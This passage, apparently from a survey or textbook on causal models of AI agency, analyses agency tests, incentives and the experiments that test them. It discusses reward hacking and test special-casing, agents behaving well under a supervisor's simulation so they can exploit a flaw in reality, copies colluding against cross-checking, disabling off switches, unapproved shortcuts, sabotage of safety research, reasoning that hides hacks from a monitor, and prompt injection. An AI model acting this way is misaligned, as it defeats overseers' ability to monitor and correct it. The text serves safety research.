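Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule before the others choose theirs. In the original audit game, a developer who credibly commits to auditing 51% of tasks makes honest work the AI's best choice, so gaming stops and the developer's expected utility rises from −1 to −0.51. Without the commitment, a developer who saw that the AI was always honest would stop auditing. The AI's incentive to be honest is small, because honest work is worth 1 to it and gaming is worth 0.96. A developer who doubted that training would respond to this difference could audit more often.

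### A causal test for agency

To do these calculations, the analyst must already know which parts of a system are agents. Kenton and colleagues propose a test for this, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would keep following its old rule if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent while training continues, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

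The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that had learned that the cheese was usually on the left, or that it usually slipped the wrong way, would go left.

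Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, stop the first mechanism's ordinary variable from affecting anything else. If the second mechanism still responds, the variable matters for its own sake.
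3. Now stop the second mechanism's ordinary variable from affecting anything else. If the mechanism no longer responds, it was adapting because of that variable's consequences. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
4. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

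The mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms for both its position and the cheese. The arrow from the position's mechanism fails the second step, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position did not affect whether it got the cheese. The algorithm therefore identifies the cheese as the utility and the position as only a means of getting it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces the correct diagram under five assumptions:

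- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected by causal paths from decisions to utilities, and separate agents are not connected in this way.
- Agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, whatever situation they are in.
- Agents always break ties in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

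The second and fifth assumptions would be very hard to satisfy with a large trained model. The experimenter would have to create many environments and retrain the model to near-optimal behaviour in each. For such systems, the algorithm is more useful as a thought experiment that helps a modeller decide where to draw the arrows.

In assistance games, the person and the assistant share a utility, so the first assumption fails and the algorithm treats them as a single agent. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the cheese were missing from the mouse's diagram, the algorithm would identify the mouse's position as its utility.

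### When the reward depends on how people react

Mechanism nodes can show an incentive that an ordinary diagram omits. For example, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, which seemed to remove its incentive to change those opinions.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Developers usually train a click predictor on past data. In the earlier example, 70% of users click on a polarising post, but only 40% would if their opinions stayed moderate. The predictor gives the polarising post 0.7, because its training data include users whose opinions the post changed, and gives the neutral post 0.5, so the recommender still shows the polarising one. If users' opinions stopped changing, new training data would lower the polarising post's prediction to 0.4, and the recommender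 would switch to the neutral post.

The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how posts change opinions, although the ordinary diagram shows no such incentive. In the mechanised diagram, an arrow runs from the mechanism for the user's new opinion to the mechanism for the reward, and another from there to the recommender's decision rule. A path-specific objective removes the first arrow by calculating clicks as if opinions had not changed.

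Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. Reward models trained on human ratings often violate this condition, because a change in how people react to the system's work changes the reward function. An analyst can still use the tests to find what the system gains under a fixed reward model, but not what it gains from the whole process of collecting ratings and retraining.

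### Which parts of a network adapt to feedback?

The same test applies to the parts of a neural network trained on human feedback. Suppose the ordinary variables are the network's internal activity, its output and the rater's score, and the internal activity includes the final number the network computes for each possible next word. A fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities, and the system picks a word at random according to those probabilities.

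If raters began to reward brief answers instead of detailed ones, further training would change the weights that produce the internal activity, so the mechanism for that activity adapts to the raters' policy. The formula that turns word scores into output would stay the same, so the output's mechanism does not adapt. The test classifies the internal activity as the decision, the rater's score as the utility and the output as a chance node.

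A diagram that treated only the output as a decision would therefore miss the incentive, described earlier, to mislead an interpretability tool.

The classification changes if the modeller draws the boundary earlier in the network, so that "internal activity" means the state of a middle layer. Training also changes the later layers, so the mapping from the middle layer to the output adapts to feedback too, and both the internal activity and the output are decisions. If the developers froze the later layers, only the internal activity would be a decision. Once training stops, neither mechanism responds to the raters, and the finished network generally no longer counts as an agent under this definition.

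### Distinguishing a wrong objective from wrong generalisation

A coding agent that fails after deployment may have been trained on a bad objective or may have generalised wrongly from a good one. In the earlier example of misgeneralisation, designers rewarded only repairs that worked, but the shortest patch was always the right one in training. If short patches work 10% of the time in a new project and long ones 80%, the trained agent still writes short patches.

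Retraining the agent in the new project is an intervention made before the policy is chosen. Training now rewards long patches, so the rate of working repairs should rise from 10% to 80%, which fixes the misgeneralisation. Retraining does not fix the wrong objective of the agent that special-cases its tests. Special-casing passes the tests with probability 0.95, compared with 0.7 for a real repair. Retraining that agent in the project where it failed leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it continues to special-case.

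In practice, retraining might fail for other reasons, for example because the agent never tries a long patch and so never learns that it works. Designers also need a reliable way to check whether a repair works, or they cannot tell whether retraining has helped.

The frozen agent may have learned to pursue short patches as a goal, or it may just repeat commands that produced them. To find out, a researcher could change the editing tool so that those commands produce long patches, and explain the change in the prompt. An agent that pursues short patches would switch to other commands, while one that acts from habit would not. Kenton and colleagues recommend testing for this kind of adaptation to determine whether a system is trying to influence a variable. The agent could pass the test by adapting within a single task, even though its weights are frozen.

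### Decision theories and collusion

Best-response relations assume that each agent treats the other agents' policies as given. This assumption may be wrong for two copies of the same model. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that mechanised models can represent and distinguish the main theories of rational choice, which differ on what an agent should infer from its own decision.

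Suppose two copies of a model check each other's work, and each finds a flaw. A copy gains 1 by reporting the other and loses 3 if the other reports it.

- **Causal decision theory** considers the effects of changing one's own decision node. This does not change what the other copy does, so reporting always gains 1. Both copies report, and each ends with −2.
- **Evidential decision theory** treats one's own decision as evidence about the other copy. If a copy thinks the other will make the same choice with probability c, reporting is worth 1 − 3c and silence is worth −3(1 − c). Silence is better if c is above two thirds.
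- **Functional decision theory** considers the effects of changing the decision rule that both copies share. Shared silence is worth 0 and shared reporting −2, so both stay silent.

Two copies could therefore collude without communicating, even though each is rewarded for reporting the other. In this example, designers could prevent this by raising the reward for a report above 3, which would make reporting the better choice under all three theories. They could also use two different models, so that each model's choice reveals less about the other's. But models trained on similar data may still behave alike. Their choices would then be evidence about each other even if they shared no decision rule, and an evidential reasoner might still stay silent. Which theory, if any, describes a particular trained model is an empirical question.

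Collusion can also develop through training, as in the earlier case of a helper that cooperates so that training will produce a cooperative partner. The mechanised diagram shows this as a path from the helper's decision rule to the partner's decision rule, then to the partner's decision, and finally to the helper's utility.

Kenton and colleagues describe a diagram in which an agent can influence its utility only through another agent's decision rule. Their assumptions rule out agents that exploit this influence. Their algorithm also cannot detect such an agent, because it holds all other mechanisms fixed when it tests a decision rule. It wrongly classifies the agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. They leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

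### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but systems may pursue goals to different degrees. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly with an objective function than without one. Kenton and colleagues object that this criterion does not work for very simple choices, such as left or right, which already have a short description. The criterion could also count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it depends only on what a system actually does.

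A measure based on adaptation avoids the second problem. For example, a researcher could vary how often special-cased code passes the tests while keeping the pass rate of real repairs at 70%. An agent that maximises its pass rate should special-case when the figure for special-cased code is 95%, 85% or 75%, and repair when it is 65%, 55% or 45%. A system that always special-cases matches only three of these six predictions, even though it behaves just like a pass-rate maximiser in the first three settings.

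Such a score depends on the researcher's guess about the goal, so a system with a low score may be pursuing a different goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a guess can also be so vague that any behaviour fits it. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy maximises it. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They cite several recent attempts to define individual agents, including a 2025 evaluation of goal-directedness in large language models, but none of these formally covers groups.

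### Groups that behave as one agent

A group of AI systems might pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent if modelling it as a single rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour. They formalise this with causal abstraction, which relates a detailed model to a simpler one. The simpler model must give the right results both without intervention and after every intervention on the detailed model that can be translated into the simpler one.

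Their first example is an actor-critic algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action and gains by being accurate. The actor chooses an action and gains when the critic's prediction for that action is high. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 3. The critic learns these values and the actor chooses B. If the rewards were swapped, the critic would update its predictions and the actor would switch to A.

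The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction, so neither maximises the real reward. A modeller who treated only the critic as an agent would find no instrumental control incentive on the environment or the reward. This would be a serious mistake when assessing reward tampering, because the combined system does act to increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a simpler diagram with one reward-maximising agent is also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a valid abstraction of the two-agent diagram.

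They also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. Under their strong form of abstraction, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' decision rules never respond to any other mechanism and the simpler model keeps all the information that the group's actions depend on. Designers could apply this result to a set of frozen models, but not if the models continue to learn or if someone selects among them based on their results.

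Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test how well countries can be modelled as agents when their citizens vote on pollution levels. The simulation has five countries and 1,000 citizens, who each benefit from their own country's pollution but are harmed by the world total. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the citizens. A neural network then translated the citizens' preferences into one utility function per country, and a simpler model with countries as the agents predicted pollution from those functions. The table compares this model's average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the original pollution levels.

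| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

By this measure, the first two voting systems make a country behave much like a single agent, but the third does not. However, for any five pollution levels, there are five utility functions that reproduce them exactly. A low error therefore depends on whether the network can learn such functions from the citizens' preferences, which a flexible enough network might do even if a country had no stable goal. The random dictator's high error may also come more from chance than from a lack of agency, since no model can predict which citizen will be picked.

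## Do trained AI systems behave as the models predict?

The agents in these diagrams choose the best policy for a known utility, and they know how their actions affect the world. A trained neural network may have a policy that is far from optimal, may misunderstand its situation, and may not pursue the reward its developers used. The diagrams could still predict its behaviour if training pushes it towards what an ideal agent would do. Researchers have therefore studied what particular training methods produce, and have tested language models directly.

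### Does a trained system pursue reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not normally produce an agent that wants reward. During training, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces what the network has just done. The network need not observe the reward or represent it internally. It ends up with whatever habits and preferences the updates strengthened.

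The coding agent shows what this implies. Suppose it special-cases the tests with probability p and otherwise attempts a repair, and one adjustable parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Policy-gradient training changes θ, on average, in proportion to

p(1 − p)(0.95 − 0.7) = 0.25 · p(1 − p).

This is 0.0225 if the agent special-cases one time in ten, about 0.00025 if it does so one time in a thousand, and zero if it never does so. Editing the tests would earn the highest reward, but an agent that never tries it never gets an update in that direction. An agent that already has other preferences may also avoid trying it, much as someone may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted. Modification-Considering Value Learning is designed to produce this kind of caution.

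The usual reply is that a system may still act as if it maximised its training reward. In the example, p rises whenever it is above zero, so with enough training the agent special-cases almost every time, as an ideal maximiser of the proxy would. The diagram then predicts its behaviour correctly, whatever happens inside the network.

The argument and the reply support different predictions. The reply is enough to predict that an agent will learn to game tests it has met thousands of times, but not that an agent will behave well until it can safely take control of its reward. Training never reinforced that plan, so the agent would have to value reward and work out the plan for itself. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. That interest could reflect a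 desire for a high score or just an attempt to understand the task.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Some learning algorithms, even simple ones, do not maximise reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse environments in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They extend the Markov decision process with a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent first.

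Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, written Q(s, a). After each step, it moves its estimate towards

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′,

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The formula assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, even if a supervisor always prevents it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore learns the best policy for a world without overrides, provided that it tries every action in every state often enough.

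Sarsa is similar but uses the value of a particular next action instead of the maximum value over next actions. If that action comes from the agent's own policy ("Virtual Sarsa"), the agent also ignores overrides. If it is the action actually carried out ("Empirical Sarsa"), the agent takes later overrides into account but ignores any override of its present action. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more reward, so they adapt to overrides in every way that raises reward.

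Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, the agent earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets a reward of −3. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

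| Algorithm | First choice | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but overridden | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but overridden | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in simulation so that the supervisor would let them exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and Virtual Sarsa arguably the safest, because both make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

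Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another environment, an agent could disable its own off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

The diagram of the real environment is not always the right one for predicting what an agent will learn. The off switch affects reward in that diagram, but Q-learning solves a different problem in which the switch does nothing. The proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action, so a large network that approximates these estimates may behave differently. The experiments did not include policy gradients, which developers commonly use to train language models.

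### Does a capable agent know its situation?

An agent can act on a diagram's incentives only if it knows something about the causal relationships the diagram represents. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have this knowledge if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. The changes are interventions on individual variables, such as fixing or shifting a variable's value, and random mixtures of these interventions.

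The proof shows how to recover an agent's knowledge from the points at which its decisions change. Suppose a program predicts whether each fault will be easy or hard to repair and scores 1 when it is right. In its normal environment, 30% of faults are hard. Experimenters replace a proportion q of the faults with hard ones and tell the program q. The proportion of hard faults is then q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half at q ≈ 0.286, where the best prediction changes from "easy" to "hard". An observer who sees only the predictions can calculate the original 30% from this value of q. With enough mixtures, an observer can recover the causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, except in a few finely tuned environments.

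The agent need not be perfect. If the program's expected score can fall short of the best possible by up to 0.1, its prediction could change anywhere between q ≈ 0.21 and q ≈ 0.36, and the observer would estimate that between 22% and 36% of faults are hard. In general, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. The observer may also miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a good policy for any objective that depends on the same variables. An agent that is robust at its assigned task therefore has much of the knowledge it would need to pursue a different objective, including one its designers did not intend. The theorem does not predict which objective the agent will pursue.

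The 2024 theorems assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so they cover prediction tasks but not reward tampering. *General agents contain world models* (2025) addresses agents that act on their environment and can observe its whole state. It shows that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of the environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that can observe only part of the state.

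"Learned a model" here means that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the network uses a separate model when it acts. Some experiments have found such a model inside a network. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and represented the state of the board internally. When researchers altered this representation, the language model's predictions changed to match.

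These results also apply only to agents that perform well under enough changes to their environment. A coding agent whose training never varied the test server may learn how its programs affect the test results without learning how the server could be altered. Whether today's systems meet this condition is an empirical question.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

The definition of an instrumental control incentive suggests testing for one by removing a variable's effect on the agent's goal and seeing whether the agent stops trying to control that variable. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran a similar experiment on ten language models. Each model did seven office-style tasks in a computer terminal, with eight variants of each task and three runs of each variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In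 one task, a cloud service was about to run out of credit. The model could scale down services and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how the number changed between matched sets of 210 runs.

| Change to the task | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| From forbidden to permitted shortcut | 4 | 17 |
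| From useful to useless shortcut, both permitted | 17 | 1 |
| From open to blocked official route, shortcut forbidden | 4 | 37 |
| From ordinary to critical stakes, shortcut forbidden | 4 | 4 |

The second row is the closest test of the theory because the shortcut's usefulness changes while permission to use it stays the same. The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped with the task, as the theory predicts. The third row also fits the theory, since an agent has more to gain from a shortcut when there is no other way to succeed.

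A model could produce this pattern by trying one tool after another until it finished the task, without comparing consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the runs and confirmed 83 shortcuts that served the task, 74 of which came after the model had tried the official route. They caution that the effect of blocking this route is specific to how their tasks worked. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model's behavior.

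The goal in these tasks came from the prompt, so the experiment tests whether models pursue an assigned task by useful means, not whether they pursue the reward from their training. Completing the task was also not the models' only goal. In a follow-up with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy. The reminder carried no penalty, so an agent that cared only about finishing the task would have ignored it.

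### Incentives in the payoff and incentives in the prompt

In a diagram, utility is part of the structure of the decision problem, but people who use language models often just state an incentive in the prompt, such as "you are graded on accuracy". *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared structural and stated incentives in 13,590 scenarios with six models.

In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each claims to value them. An agent counts as lying if it overstates its true valuation by more than 10%. The penalty for misstatement was set at 0, 80 or 250. At 250, lying could never benefit an agent, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. The sixth model, Llama 3.3, barely changed its behaviour. In a committee task, the incentive depended on whether the agent's favoured candidate won. In the other four tasks,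 the incentive only restated or emphasised a goal the agent already had.

Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply manipulation changed with each incentive and averaged the size of the effect across models. The average was 0.250 in the bargaining task and 0.181 in the committee task, compared with 0.010 to 0.079 in the other tasks. They conclude that stating an incentive is not enough to change behaviour unless the payoff changes too.

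The contrast fits the theory but is hard to interpret. The two kinds of incentive appeared in different tasks, and Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across tasks. An ideal agent would also ignore many of the stated incentives, because emphasising an existing goal amounts to multiplying every utility by the same positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The weak response could therefore mean either that models ignore such statements or that they respond to them correctly.

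The averages also combine very different results from individual models. One stated incentive appeared in an email-sorting task, where, under hidden instructions, messages on a certain topic counted against the agent's performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had slopes of 0.203 and 0.187, about as large as the average for the committee task, while GPT-5.5 showed no response to the incentive.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, similarly reports that persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models. A policy that gave agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but it cost 4.8 times as much, so the improvement may come from extra computation rather than a response to incentives.

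### Changing only the training reward

None of these experiments changed the models' training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on the same prompts from the same starting point, one with the intended reward and one with a wrong reward. They used three base models and three tasks:

- **Length:** The prompt sets a word limit, but the wrong reward pays only for answers that exceed it.
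- **Judging:** The model scores two responses that people like equally. The wrong reward pays it to favour the one written by Gemini over the one written by Claude.
- **Coding:** The prompt asks for a correct program. The wrong reward pays only for programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one.

The models trained on the wrong reward hacked it 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. This is strong evidence that models come to act as if they maximised their training reward, even when that reward contradicts the prompt. Most of the 5% was probably unintentional error, since all of it came from the coding task, where any partly correct program counts as a hack.

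The models' written reasoning gave little sign of what they had learned. In the length task, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. On some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A second language model, used as a monitor, read the reasoning but not the answer and flagged only 18% of the hacks. Unlike in the MONA loan experiment, training did not penalise the text that the monitor read.

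This fits Turner's claim that a network can learn to earn reward without thinking about it. But written reasoning may omit part of what a network computes, so it cannot show that the network doesn't represent the reward. The reasoning became much more informative when Yan and Hewitt had another model infer a description of the reward and included that description in half of the training prompts. The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks, and some models wrote statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task.

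These wrong rewards were more extreme than most real mistakes. The length reward is the exact opposite of the intended one, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a proxy. The experiment shows that behaviour follows the reward, but it does not measure how often a reasonable-looking proxy leads to hacking.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that the company had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Later safety training with ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but some problems remained when it worked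 as an agent.

An influence diagram of the coding task predicts the cheating but not the sabotage, because sabotage was not rewarded in training. The team also found that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. The actions and rewards were similar with and without that statement, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned. One explanation is that the model associates forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour described in the text it was trained on. The information the researchers supplied about cheating may also have influenced the result.

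### Giving an agent a diagram of its own decision

Influence diagrams can also serve as instructions for a language model. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts. Software checks the diagram for mistakes such as cycles. The model then receives the diagram as text, uses it to predict the consequences of each action, and can update it after each step.

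On risky smartphone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% of the time with this method, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that asked it to consider safety first. In one task, a user asked the agent to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. With the safety prompt, the agent noted that it should not share sensitive information but then shared the message. With the diagram, which included a utility node for privacy violations, it asked for the user's consent. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, the method raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 31% to 47%, but the model still completed the harmful action in 42% of them.

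These experiments test whether reasoning about consequences makes a model more cautious, not whether the model maximises the utilities in its diagram. The diagram itself may not cause the extra caution. The instructions tell the model to label each utility as "helpful" or "safety", which draws attention to safety regardless of the graph's structure. The method also gives the model more opportunities to reason, at about three times the cost per action. When Hahm and colleagues stopped the model from updating its diagram, refusals on the smartphone tasks fell from 80% to 37%. This shows that reconsidering risks as new information arrives helps, but a plain list of risks, updated just as often, might have worked as well.

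The diagram's reliability also depends on the model that draws it. In ten tasks, a message or post on the phone contained malicious instructions. With the diagram, GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks, up from one without it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes added incorrect nodes to its diagram in response to the malicious instructions.
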